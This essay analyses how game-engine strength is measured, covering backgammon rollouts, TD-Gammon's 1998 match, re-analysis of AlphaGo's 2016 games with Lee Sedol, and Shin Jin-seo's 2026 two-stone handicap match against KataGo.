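For example, suppose a position has three reasonable moves, and the second and third are 0.1 and 0.6 pawns worse than the best. With $c = 1$ and $s = 0.2$, a player chooses them 60%, 37% and 3% of the time. A stronger player with $s = 0.1$ chooses them 73%, 27% and 0.2% of the time. If every alternative to the best move loses a rook, both players will almost always find the best move, so the position has little effect on their estimated strength.

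Regan and Haworth fitted the parameters to large sets of tournament games by players with different ratings. The parameters varied smoothly with Elo rating, which means that the quality of a person's moves predicts their results reasonably well. They also found little or no rating inflation over the decades they studied. Results alone can't easily show this, since ratings only compare players with their contemporaries. Regan later wrote that he could estimate a player's rating from only the moves that engines score as big mistakes.

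This supports the use of move analysis for comparing people. Applying it to programs requires more caution, because human errors tend to follow familiar patterns, and those patterns connect the parameters to the ratings. A program with a serious fault might make no errors in 99% of positions but lose the game in one type of position that humans find easy. A model fitted to human games could give such a program a high rating despite the fault.

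### Backgammon matches that looked different afterwards

Backgammon is the clearest example of how re-analysis can change the verdict on a match. A normal win is worth one point, a *gammon* two and a *backgammon* three. With the *doubling cube*, a player may offer to double the stakes before rolling the dice, and the opponent must either accept or concede the game at the current stakes.

The *equity* of a position is the average number of points a player can expect from it. To estimate equity, analysts use a *rollout*. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, describe the method, which is to play the position out many times with different dice, using the same program for both sides, and average the results. A common length is 1,296 games. If the result of a single game has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the standard error of the average is

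$$\frac{1.3}{\sqrt{1296}} \approx 0.036$$

points. So a rollout can measure the cost of a mistake much more accurately than the game in which it occurred. It still inherits the faults of the program that plays it. If that program handles a type of position badly, the rollout will undervalue the side that needs to play such positions well.

At IBM, Gerald Tesauro developed TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon mainly by playing against itself. In 1998 it played 100 games over three days against the world champion, Malcolm Davis, who won by 8 points. Tesauro and Davis both analysed the games afterwards and came to similar conclusions.

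According to the rollouts, TD-Gammon's moves lost an average of 0.050 points per game, while Davis's lost 0.183. Over 100 games, the difference is about 13 points in the program's favour. Tesauro wrote that this might have been "a superhuman level of performance", apart from "one horrible blunder". In game 16, TD-Gammon lost 0.9 points of equity by raising the stakes to 8 when it shouldn't have, and it went on to lose 32 points in that game.

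Without that game, TD-Gammon would have finished 24 points ahead. Leaving it out isn't a fair correction, because the program did make the mistake, even though the dice then greatly increased the loss. The difference in move quality is better evidence. If the result of a single game with the doubling cube has a standard deviation of about 3 points, the total over 100 games has a standard deviation of 30 points, so chance can easily outweigh both Davis's margin and the program's 13-point advantage from better moves.

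Bias in TD-Gammon's equity estimates is a plausible explanation for the blunder. *The neural net backgammon programs*, an enthusiast's guide, notes that these estimates were often systematically too high or too low. This rarely affected TD-Gammon's choice between moves, because it usually still ranked them correctly. But a doubling decision depends on the position's actual value, so the same bias could lead to a serious mistake.

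This match is one of the best-documented cases of a program that looks superhuman with bugs, but the evidence has limits. Tesauro was judging his own program, although Davis's agreement makes this less of a concern. Tesauro also said that the analysis wasn't definitive. The error rates of 0.050 and 0.183 cover only moves, not doubling decisions.

Two earlier matches show how the analysis can agree or disagree with the score:

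| Match | Score | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1979: BKG 9.8 against world champion Luigi Villa | The program won 7–1 | The program missed the best play in 8 of 73 positions where it had a choice; Villa was right almost every time |
| 1993: TD-Gammon against Bill Robertie, a leading player | The program lost by 1 point over 40 games | The program lost 0.176 points per game through moves and doubling decisions; Robertie lost 0.269 |

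BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, but its developer, Hans Berliner, concluded that Villa had played better. Five games were too few to even out the luck of the dice. In the 1993 match, TD-Gammon lost less equity than Robertie on doubling decisions, so its weakness with the cube didn't appear in every match. An excellent average over 40 games may not show how a program will play in the kinds of position it handles badly.

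### When no stronger judge exists

When a program is the strongest at its game, as AlphaGo was in March 2016, there is no better engine to check its moves. The developers of such a program can let it search for longer and compare the answers, as KataGo's developers did on the 7-by-7 board, but the longer search may repeat the same mistake.

An analyst can also look for evaluations that contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues (2023) proposed consistency checks, which can reveal when an engine gives different values to equivalent positions, even if the analyst doesn't know the correct value. For example, rotating a Go board by 90 degrees doesn't change who is winning. If an engine gives Black a 71% win rate in the original position and 38% after the rotation, at least one estimate must be off by 16.5 percentage points or more.

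The rules of Go provide several such checks:

- Rotations and reflections give eight versions of a position, which should all have the same value.
- Swapping the colours of all stones, the player to move and the side that receives komi should swap the players' win rates.
- Giving White more komi should never increase Black's chance of winning.
- If two sequences of moves lead to the same position and the same future moves are legal, the value should be the same.
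- If both sides play the moves that the engine expected, its win rate shouldn't change much.

The last check needs only the program's record of a game. If its estimated win rate falls from 80% to 30% while the opponent plays only expected moves, either the earlier or the later estimate was wrong. If the opponent played an unexpected move, the program may have overlooked a strong reply.

Solved positions allow an additional test. Husna and Müller suggest measuring the engine's errors separately for winning and losing moves. The engine should assign win rates near 100% to winning moves and near 0% to losing moves. Similar win rates for both indicate that it can't reliably distinguish them in that position, even if it happens to choose a winning move.

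An engine that fails a consistency check has certainly made an error, but the check doesn't show which of its answers is wrong. To find out, analysts can have people or programs play out the failed positions from both sides and see which estimate was closer to the result. Passing is much weaker evidence of strength, because an engine may misjudge a group in the same way in all eight orientations. An engine that averages its estimates over the eight versions will pass the rotation check automatically.

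## What re-analysis shows about AlphaGo's games with Lee Sedol

Yudkowsky expected superhuman engines to settle the matter within a few years. People have since run such engines on the Seoul games, but the published findings are limited. AI Sensei, a website that reviews Go games with KataGo, covered game 2 in December 2019, and its *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) covers game 4. Neither review states the network version or the number of visits. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* describes what modern AI finds in games 1 and 4 but doesn't name the engine. In the forum post *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero*, a user tested one move of game 4 with Leela Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaGo Zero, and stated the settings.

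These analyses show who was ahead at some moments and support a fairly firm judgment of the most famous move of the match. But none of them uses ELF OpenGo or gives a point loss for any move by either player, so we can't use them to calculate an average error for Lee or AlphaGo, which would be the best measure of the gap between them.

Evidence about AlphaGo from one game applies to the others, because the program was meant to stay unchanged for the whole match. A developer said so at the start of game 2, according to a participant in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*.

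### Games 1 to 3

Go Magic reports that AlphaGo was comfortable from very early in game 1 and that its small advantage grew steadily after the first fight, although many commentators thought Lee was comfortable until late in the game. Go Magic's account supports Kierulf's suspicion that AlphaGo was already winning when it played its "slack" move 80. Lee said afterwards that he had made a critical error near the beginning.

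David Ormerod, who reviewed the games for the website Go Game Guru, agreed that AlphaGo was better early on. But he thought Lee began a comeback at move 81 and didn't lose the game until move 129. If AlphaGo's lead grew steadily, there was no such comeback. The score lead at moves 80 and 128 would show who is right, but Go Magic gives no figures.

Game 2 is harder to reconcile with the live commentary. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* calls it a very even game throughout, but says Lee was more than 10 points behind when he resigned. Either AlphaGo gained most of those points near the end or the commentators missed its lead. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* supports the second explanation, reporting that AlphaGo's own evaluation showed a steady advantage during the last quarter, when Lee was short of time. This report is second-hand, but Lee also called the game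 "a very clear loss" on his part, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

The best-known move of this game is AlphaGo's move 37. Go players name each point by its column letter, skipping I, and its row number. AlphaGo played at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone at Q11. This is a shoulder hit, which presses a stone down towards the edge of the board. Players normally avoid it on the fifth line because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the fourth. A viewer in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* had seen comments that Gu Li, a Chinese 9 dan, and other professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, apparently this one.

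*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* explains how the stone helped AlphaGo. The stone also had influence towards the centre and the top of the board, so Lee defended that area at P11 instead of blocking at Q10. In the endgame, AlphaGo pushed his border on the right side two rows further back than a wall starting at Q10 would have put it.

In AI Sensei's review, KataGo chose the same point after one extra exchange, which also supports the move. KataGo learned from its own games, while AlphaGo started from human ones, so this agreement doesn't come from a shared database. It is good evidence that the people who laughed at the move were wrong, but it doesn't show how many points the move gained or whether AlphaGo lost anything by leaving out the exchange.

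AlphaGo's move 167 in the same game looked like a blatant mistake to commentators because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. An Younggil later suggested that such a slack move might be better understood as a declaration of victory. He could be right if AlphaGo was already about ten points ahead.

AlphaGo appeared to be ahead early in game 3. An thought Lee's move 31 might have lost the game, and Andrew Jackson, who commentated for the American Go Association, considered it already decided by move 35. The British Go Association describes Lee as struggling from the moment his early attack failed. So professionals could recognise a large AlphaGo lead when it came from a failed attack. They had more trouble in games 1 and 2, where the lead came from the value of influence and many small exchanges.

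### Does move 78 work?

In game 4, AlphaGo played Black and had built a large area in the centre and at the top. By move 77 it was about ten points ahead, according to Go Magic. Lee then played move 78 at L11, wedging a stone between Black's stones at K11 and M11. The stone had two liberties, L10 and L12. AlphaGo could have left it with only one by playing L10, but played K10 instead.

During the game, Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo had only realised its mistake around move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported his clarification that "realisation" just meant the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". AlphaGo's search also used fast playouts, so its estimated win rate may have been slightly different.

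On the day of game 4, Michael Redmond said that Lee's move 78 was "really brilliant" and enabled Lee to win (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4*, 2016). By the next day, he had gone through the variations and was convinced that the move didn't work (Garlock, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, 2016). DeepMind's team went over the key positions with him twice and was still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake.

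Others had doubted the move during the game. A participant in apetresc's forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) noted that Myungwan Kim and a fellow commentator couldn't make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. Kim's answer for Black was L10, according to a reply in *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* (2018). Gu Li called the wedge divine, but another participant in the 2016 thread checked Gu's and Ke Jie's streams and found that neither player had discussed L10, so their praise is weak evidence against Kim's line.

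Engine analysis supports Kim and Redmond. AI Sensei reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead for Black in the continuation, and Go Magic also has Black winning comfortably after move 78. *Analysing KataGo* compared KataGo with an exact solver and found mistakes, but most were very small. Professionals had also independently reached the same verdict and found a specific refutation, so move 78 almost certainly doesn't save the game against best play.

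The wedge may still have been Lee's best move, even if he was losing. A participant in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* argued that it was both the best option available and the one most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong. But according to a reply to the Leela Zero post, some professionals said the wedge could have worked if Lee had first played G11. The person who posted the reply asked whether later analysis had confirmed this, and nobody answered. If it is true, Lee missed a win by playing the wedge too early. Anyone with KataGo could check by adding White's stone at G11 and Black's best answer, then playing L11 and L10.

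### Why Leela Zero's silence proves little

The user who tested Leela Zero ran it with a small network of 10 blocks (groups of layers) and had it analyse White's options after move 77 for about 5 million playouts. It estimated Black's win rate at above 80%, and its search never included L11. The user rightly concluded that either L11 was a bad move or Leela Zero had failed to find a good one.

The bonus $u$ in the search formula explains how a strong move can go unexamined for so long. In full, it is

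$$u = c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N},$$

where $P$ and $N$ are again the move's policy probability and its number of simulations, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of simulations from the position, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search assumes that an untried move is worth 0.1 less than its current favourite. It will then try the move for the first time when $P\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}$ exceeds 0.1 (ignoring the favourite's own small bonus), or when

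$$N_{\text{total}} > \left(\frac{0.1}{P}\right)^2.$$

The search needs a million simulations before it first tries a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 100 million for a move with a probability of 1 in 100,000. After 5 million simulations, any move with a probability below about 1 in 22,000 would still be untried, even if it would win the game. The search rejects such a move without trying it, because of what the policy network learned from other positions.

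These networks are least reliable in unusual positions. Jane Street says that otherwise superhuman engines have known blind spots for specific unusual shapes and for large fights across the board. Its example is Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a classical problem in which engines missed many of the key moves. When a move wedges into the middle of the opponent's framework, surrounded by half-captured stones, an analyst should force the engine to examine it.

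The user next put L11 on the board and had Leela Zero play Black's side. Even after a million playouts, it chose K10, the same reply as AlphaGo, so it had missed both Lee's move and the refutation. This makes Leela Zero a poor judge of move 79, since an analyst who compared its choice with AlphaGo's would have recorded no error.

It also suggests that AlphaGo wouldn't have found L10 by thinking a little longer. AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions per second, according to Hassabis's remarks in the British Go Association's match report, and it took about a minute for move 79, or roughly 600,000 positions. Leela Zero used more than that and reached the same wrong answer. Positions and playouts aren't exactly equivalent, but they are close enough for this comparison.

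### Where AlphaGo lost game 4

Leela Zero's choices matched the game until move 83, where AlphaGo had played N8. Leela Zero's top choice was L15 for the first 1.7 million playouts and L14 after that. From there, one copy of Leela Zero played Lee's side and an identical copy played Black, with 2 million playouts a move, and Black won.

If that result is right, AlphaGo gave away much of its lead at move 79 but didn't lose the game there, and its decisive mistake came at move 83 or later. This is compatible with Hassabis's account, since he called move 79 the mistake but didn't say it was the only one. Commentators on Go Game Guru thought Lee took the lead around move 92.

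But one game between two copies of a small network is weak evidence. The copy playing White had failed to find the wedge, so it may also have missed the best way to follow it up. The user believed Leela Zero was as strong as a top professional at such high playouts, and wondered whether it might be stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, but gave no games as evidence for either point. A convincing test would have several recent engines play both sides many times from the position after K10.

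The user also speculated that DeepMind let Lee win to avoid the bad publicity of a 5–0 score. This is less plausible because Leela Zero made the same first mistake, and nobody had a reason to make it lose.

A better explanation is that AlphaGo had done almost no analysis of L11 before Lee played it. According to a participant in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Hassabis said that the policy network gave the move a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. The participant pointed out that a program of this type keeps the relevant part of its search from previous turns, so it already has a large store of analysis when the opponent plays an expected move. After L11, AlphaGo had to search the position nearly from scratch.

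A chart of thinking times in the same thread shows that AlphaGo took its usual minute or so for move 79 and only took longer at move 87, after its evaluation had dropped. A human usually stops to think after a surprising move, but AlphaGo apparently didn't take extra time until its evaluation changed. The error in its evaluation therefore also delayed the extra search that might have limited the damage.

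AlphaGo then played a series of strange moves that lost points, apparently on the chance that Lee would answer them wrongly. The several large errors between moves 87 and 101 followed from one misjudged fight and a poor way of playing when behind, but an analyst who only tallied point losses could mistake them for separate faults.

AlphaGo's choice at move 79 looks like an error that a top human might also make under time pressure. *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* reports that An, a professional, hadn't seen the reply at L10 while watching the game. An amateur in the thread found this odd, because L10 was one of his first ideas. The delay until move 87 and the collapse that followed are better evidence of a specific fault in the program.

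### Game 5: a lost group and a steady win rate

AlphaGo's own record is most useful for game 5, in which it played White. *Renewal*, Fan, Gu and Zhou's commentary on the game, traces the rise in AlphaGo's estimated win rate from 56% after move 26 to 92% at move 144. Part of the 56% probably came from playing White, because Garlock reported that AlphaGo's data showed a preference for that colour, which would put its estimate above 50% on the empty board.

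People following the game saw it very differently. Ormerod thought Lee had taken the lead by move 58 and that AlphaGo had only drawn level by move 90, when its own estimate of its chance of winning was 84%. The British Go Association describes Lee as struggling but a little ahead after he later invaded a corner. Hassabis had access to the program's estimates but still called the game "nail-biting" in a tweet quoted in Rosen's *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go*.

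A human professional's analysis gives some support to AlphaGo's evaluation of the opening. Lee seemed to have taken a lot of territory by move 25. Nie Weiping, a Chinese professional, tested this impression by mentally removing four white stones and four black stones that roughly cancelled out. In the position that remained, Black's stones were too close together to work efficiently. He concluded that White was ahead, which agrees with AlphaGo's estimate of 56%.

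Fan and colleagues also list moves by Lee that AlphaGo would have replaced:

| Lee's move | AlphaGo's preference | Position after AlphaGo's line |
|---|---|---|
| 17: attacks a white group | A simple extension | Even |
| 31: plays in contact with a white stone | Taking the corner | Roughly even |
| 43: pushes into White's position | A different way to start the fight | Better for Lee than the actual game |
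| 79: makes his group safe | Extending into the centre | Uncertain |
| 143: defends | A wedge at the point White took next | White still wins |

The last column gets worse for Lee as the game goes on, but no single move explains the whole change. Even move 79, which Fan and colleagues think Lee may have regretted more than any other in the match, didn't hurt Lee's position much by AlphaGo's measure. AlphaGo's win rate rose by less than 6 percentage points across all the moves from 68 to 80. AlphaGo's analysis also supported Lee's move 69, which some commentators had criticised for going too deep into White's area.

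All these judgments come from AlphaGo, however, which was one of the players, and its evaluations of its own moves are the least reliable. In the fight before move 58, several live commentators had noticed a problem for Black. Fan and colleagues show that White could have connected its stones with a severe threat, and they write that the game would have been decided immediately if White had escaped. Instead, AlphaGo, playing White, made an exchange that let Black kill the group, yet its estimated win rate barely changed.

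This was bound to happen whether or not the move was a mistake. An engine's win rate before it moves is its estimate for the move it is about to play. After the move, it evaluates the same line from one move further on, so the win rate changes only if the additional search finds something new.

Suppose the connection really wins 90% of the time, but the engine gives it only 60%. The sacrifice really wins 68%, and the engine gives it 66%. It chooses the sacrifice:

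| | Connection | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of winning | 90% | 68% |
| Engine's estimate | 60% | 66% |

The engine estimated its chance of winning at 66% both before and after the move, but the move lowered its actual chance by 22 percentage points. The engine's record will never show that loss, even if it evaluates every later position correctly, because its estimate before the move was 66% when its actual chance was 90%.

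In game 4, AlphaGo overestimated its position, and the error became apparent when the fight went wrong. A missed opportunity, like the one in this example, is not revealed in this way. The game record would look the same if the sacrifice really was the best move.

AlphaGo did get something in return for the dead stones. At move 60, it started a sequence that Black could have refuted earlier in the game. The refutation no longer worked because the sequence could now bring the dead group back to life. Fan and colleagues suggest that this may have been the compensation AlphaGo was playing for. According to the British Go Association, Redmond estimated that AlphaGo's mistake in that corner lost only about 5 points.

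An independent engine could decide between these views by searching both moves equally, including the connection that AlphaGo rejected, and comparing the results. But the engine must be able to read the fight. Redmond guessed that AlphaGo had missed a "tombstone squeeze", a long capturing sequence that human players learn to recognise as a pattern. An analyst should first play out the squeeze and check whether the engine finds each step. Otherwise the engine might repeat AlphaGo's mistake and rate the move as good, as Leela Zero would have done with move 79 of game 4.

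### Yudkowsky's conjecture, part by part

Yudkowsky's 2016 conjecture combined five claims that can be true or false separately. He made the first four below before game 4 and the last after it.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Professionals misread who was ahead | Confirmed |
| Lee's chances declined slowly through subtly imperfect moves | Undecided |
| AlphaGo could have won while giving Lee a one-stone handicap | Undecided |
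| Humans can't identify AlphaGo's mistakes | Refuted |
| AlphaGo was superhuman, with faults in some positions | The faults are confirmed; "superhuman" is undecided |

The evidence that commentators misread the games is strongest in game 1, where a later engine's analysis contradicts theirs, and at move 37, where KataGo's evaluation agrees with AlphaGo's. In game 5, AlphaGo's estimates also differed widely from the commentary, but this is weaker evidence because AlphaGo was judging its own position. Yudkowsky had suggested that people underestimated AlphaGo's position, and in game 4 some also overestimated Lee's winning move. But the commentators weren't always wrong, since they saw early in game 3 that Lee was in trouble.

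Lee's position plausibly declined slowly in games 1 and 5. In game 5, each published win rate for AlphaGo is higher than the one before, and AlphaGo preferred other moves to Lee's at many points where he seemed to be doing fine. But the win rate rose unevenly, by 8 percentage points in the ten moves after move 80 and only 2 in the next sixteen, and the few published values can't show whether it fell in between. More importantly, Yudkowsky attributed the decline to "subtly imperfect moves", which is a claim about the sizes of Lee's errors. If most of the decline came from a few 4-point mistakes, AlphaGo could have been ahead for as long as Yudkowsky supposed without playing at a level that humans can't follow.

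The margins don't settle the handicap claim either. In a one-stone handicap, the weaker player usually takes Black and White gives up all but half a point of komi, or about 7 points in these games. According to the British Go Association, Lee finished more than 10 points behind in game 2 and about 2.5 behind in game 5. If we subtract 7 points from each margin, AlphaGo still wins game 2 but loses game 5. But this calculation is unreliable, because AlphaGo didn't try to win by more than half a point. With less komi, it would have needed a larger lead on the board and would have chosen different moves.

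Move 79 of game 4 is a counterexample to the claim that people can't identify AlphaGo's mistakes. Kim found the right answer, and analysis with later engines confirmed that Black was winning. Yudkowsky's rule may still have been right for most of AlphaGo's moves, including move 37.

AlphaGo clearly had faults, but it is less clear how rare they were. It made a serious error in game 4 and may have missed a winning continuation in game 5, both in complicated close-range fights. Two such cases in five games would be a lot for a program whose errors are supposed to occur only in unusual positions. But Lee was looking for complications by then, so these games may have produced more of them than usual. AlphaGo's developers couldn't have estimated the error rate from their own records. After game 4, DeepMind's team acknowledged that weaknesses are hard to find "from internal evaluations alone",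 in remarks quoted by beSUCCESS, a Korean technology news site.

To show that AlphaGo was superhuman apart from these faults, we would need evidence that it lost clearly fewer points than top humans on its other moves. The same data would test the Monte Carlo explanation for the even-looking games. KataGo is free and the game records are public. Searching each of the 1,033 moves three times, at 10,000 visits per search, would take about 31 million visits, or less than nine hours on a computer that manages 1,000 visits a second.

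## Measure the margin with handicap games

A handicap match measures the gap between two players without using a reference engine. The gap is the head start the weaker player needs to score 50%.

Even games can't measure it well once a program wins nearly all of them. A program that is 800 Elo points stronger than its human opponents loses about one game in 100, and one that is 1,200 points stronger loses about one in 1,000. In a match of 100 games, either of them might lose once or not at all. If a program wins a share $p$ of $n$ games, the standard error of its estimated Elo gap is approximately

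$$\frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

A match of 100 games between evenly matched players measures their rating difference with a standard error of about 35 Elo points. When one side scores 99%, the same precision takes about 2,500 games, which is more than any top professional has time to play.

The judge can adjust the head start more finely with komi than with stones. Nate Morse told Lantz that he practises against KataGo by taking Black and receiving 35 points of komi. A judge could start a series at 18 points, add 3 whenever the human loses and take away 3 whenever the human wins. The handicap would hover around the level at which each side wins half the games.

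### What two stones are worth

In a two-stone game, Black has two stones on the board before White's first move, and White gets half a point of komi. We can convert this into points in three steps:

1. Moving first on an empty board is worth about 7 points, which is what komi normally makes up for. White gets only half a point here, so Black keeps about 6.5.
2. Black's second stone has the same effect as White passing once. A pass at the start turns a 7-point advantage into a 7-point disadvantage, so it should cost about 14 points. KataGo's estimates, collected in *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, come to 12–15 points for each extra stone.
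3. The total is therefore between 18.5 and 21.5 points.

KataGo's estimate for the two-stone games in Seoul was 18.5 points, at the low end of this range. Morse gets 18 to 18.5 by counting the handicap as one and a half passes, while 羊城晚报 put it at about 17. The half point isn't reliable, especially since *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* notes that KataGo has trouble accounting for komi in handicap positions. At 12 points per extra stone, a three-stone handicap is worth about 30.5 points and a six-stone handicap about 66.5.

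### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The Korea Baduk Association organised the July 2026 match to mark ten years since Lee played AlphaGo, according to International Business Times. Shin chose two stones because he thought three would give him the advantage, Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. So he expected the gap to be less than about 30.5 points.

Shin had five hours and KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to all the detailed reports. The Go server Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards in parallel, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*. According to 羊城晚报, KataGo was banned from computing during Shin's time, which fits Morse's remark that the sponsors might lift the ban next year.

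KataGo also has special settings for handicap games. Morse said that some of them "were tuned down a little bit" for this match, but he didn't give the values, and no other report confirms the change.

The rules let a player resign only after two-thirds of the time limit had passed, and only if a large group had died or the gap had reached 30 points, according to Segye Ilbo's *[속보] 신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용*. Son's figures for game 1 fall slightly short of both thresholds, so the organisers may have applied the rule loosely. Still, this match produced a margin for every game, which the AlphaGo match didn't.

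| Game | Date in July 2026 | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | KataGo | Shin resigned when 28.8 points behind | 245 |
| 2 | 19 | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

In game 1, KataGo's second move approached a corner from three spaces away. The coach of the Korean national team, who was commentating, said he had never seen the move before. Shin thought it might have lost about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. His win rate first fell below 99% at move 76 and was in the 80s by move 90, according to NOWnews' *AI讓兩子照擊潰韓國棋王！開場勝率99％無用 賽後認第二手就嚇到*. He then tried to capture a large white group in the centre, but it escaped and he lost his lead.

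IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* described how Shin began game 2 with a known 53-move sequence that settled about a quarter of the board. Morse explained that KataGo has no information about what its opponent has memorised. The sequence looked full of chances for mistakes, but it was safe for Shin because he had learned the answers from KataGo.

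Shin had planned to avoid fights, but he later cut White's central group in two and won the battle that followed. His win rate dropped to 89% at one point. Korea JoongAng Daily places the cut at move 102 and Kyunghyang Shinmun at move 160. Move 160 is more likely, because IBTimes Australia reports that Shin kept his lead past move 150, before the fight. 羊城晚报 also reports that the game lasted 299 moves, while others report 290, but all the reports agree on the margin.

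Game 3 had no large fight. Shin built a territory that stretched from the top of the board to the centre. The Korea Times reported that his win rate never fell below 95%, while Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다* reported that it never fell below 99%.

### Why the 99% win rate was misleading

KataGo gave Shin a 99% win rate at the start of each game, but according to IBTimes Australia, he said he had never beaten a comparable engine in practice with two stones. 박, in *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까*, reports only that Shin hadn't won such a game before he was offered the match, so he may have won some while preparing. Even so, a player with a 99% chance of winning would lose two games in a row only once in 10,000 tries.

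The 99% is the chance that Black wins if KataGo plays both sides from the starting position. An 18.5-point lead is nearly decisive between equal players of that strength. But Shin loses more points per move than KataGo does, so his lead tends to shrink.

Suppose Shin loses an average of $\ell$ points more than KataGo over a whole game, and the final margin follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. His chance of winning is then

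$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{18.5-\ell}{\sigma}\right).$$

For equal players, $\ell$ is 0, and a 99% win rate implies a standard deviation of about 8 points. If we keep that value and change only $\ell$, we get:

| Points Shin loses relative to KataGo | His chance of winning with two stones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 15 | 67% |
| 18.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 21% |

If each side makes 120 moves, a loss of 18.5 points averages about 0.15 points per move. A commentator wouldn't notice errors that small, but together they are enough to turn a 99% win rate into an even game.

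According to 박, Shin treated any win rate below 98% in the opening or middle game as a warning sign. He put his chances of winning at less than 10% if a fight broke out in the middle game and at 60–70% or more if he could reach a close endgame. If we take 10% and 65%, he had to reach a close endgame in about 73% of his games to win half of them.

A judge needs results from similar games to turn an engine's win rate into a forecast for a human. With a few hundred handicap games between professionals and the engine, the judge could count how often the professional won after the engine had shown a win rate of 99%, 95% or 90%. Keren's correction for weakened chess engines uses the same idea.

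### What the 2–1 score supports

The exact 95% interval for Shin's chance of winning a two-stone game runs from 9% to 99%. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time, and a player with a 50% chance would do so half the time. Shin was right not to claim that he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

The score suggests that two stones were enough for Shin, but he finished 4.3 points behind on average because his loss in game 1 was much larger than his two wins. Adding this deficit to the 18.5-point head start suggests that two stones were slightly too few and that he would need about 23 points for an even match.

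But the three margins have a standard deviation of about 21 points, so their average has a standard error of about 12 points. The loss in game 1 may also exaggerate the gap, because a player who is behind has to take risks that often make the defeat larger.

The match is better evidence against a very large gap. The Korea Times reports that some analysts had suggested Shin might need six stones. If so, he would finish two-stone games an average of 48 points behind. Even with a standard deviation of 21 points, he would win at least two of three games in fewer than one in 1,000 matches. If the true gap were three stones, he would do so in about one in five. The result therefore makes a six-stone gap implausible for Shin against KataGo under these conditions, but not a three-stone gap.

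Morse mentioned that Game 3 could suggest a gap much smaller than two stones, but didn't believe it. Shin started 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so he lost only 7 points of his lead. That is about the value of komi, which would mean he could be competitive in an even game.

Shin deliberately gave up some of those points to keep the position simple, but in an even game he would not start with a lead he could give up. Kyunghyang Shinmun quotes him as saying that it would be hard to win an even game by defending. He would have to return to his usual fighting style, where he thinks KataGo has the greatest advantage.

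### Results against other professionals

Shin is well ahead of the other top players, so his result is weak evidence of how they would do. More games are available for FineArt, a Chinese engine that plays on the Fox Go server and gives two stones to any professional who challenges it. Morse told Lantz that it wins about 90% of these games, or slightly fewer against the very best. Professionals who beat it usually win by half a point or a point and a half, far less than Shin's 11.5-point margin over KataGo.

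We can use the same normal distribution to estimate how many more points these professionals would need. A player who wins 10% of games finishes an average of 1.28 standard deviations behind. That is about 10 points if the standard deviation is 8, as between equal engines, and about 27 if it is 21, as in Shin's match. With the two stones, the total handicap is 29 to 46 points, or about three to four stones.

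Other reports are consistent with this. 박 quotes a Korea Baduk Association official as saying that other professionals can't hold out against KataGo with three stones and sometimes lose with four. A discussion on the Online Go forums, *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*, describes a video series in which a player called Yoonyoung played KataGo, mostly with three stones, and lost every game.

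The FineArt games are casual, though. Players have one minute per move and nothing at stake, so they may experiment or give up early. Professionals also choose when to challenge the engine. Morse's 90% is an estimate from someone who follows these games.

Lee Sedol's handicap match is harder to interpret. In December 2019 he played three games against HanDol, a South Korean engine, and lost 2–1. He won game 1 with a handicap, but White, unusually, also received komi. Smith (2019) pointed out in *Human vs AI handicap go* that this made the handicap smaller, since two stones with 7.5 points of komi give Black a lead of about 11.5 points instead of 18.5. Lee apparently had no handicap in game 2, so the overall score mixes handicap and even games and can't be compared directly with Shin's.

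### How training with engines moved the human baseline

Professionals in 2026 have spent years learning from the kind of program they are playing against. Park Jung-sang thinks that without that training, even three-stone games would have been hard. Shin credits studying KataGo with making him the world's top player, according to NOWnews' *圍棋「最強AI」為何輸了？*.

If Park is right, the best players of 2016 would have needed a handicap of more than 30 points against the KataGo of 2026. I estimate from the margins of Shin's match that today's best players need about 23, so the best humans may have gained half a stone or more in ten years.

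Both figures are rough. Park was giving an impression, and the estimate of 23 points has a standard error of 12. Using a reference engine to compare the point loss of top professionals in 2016 and 2026 could measure the change more directly.

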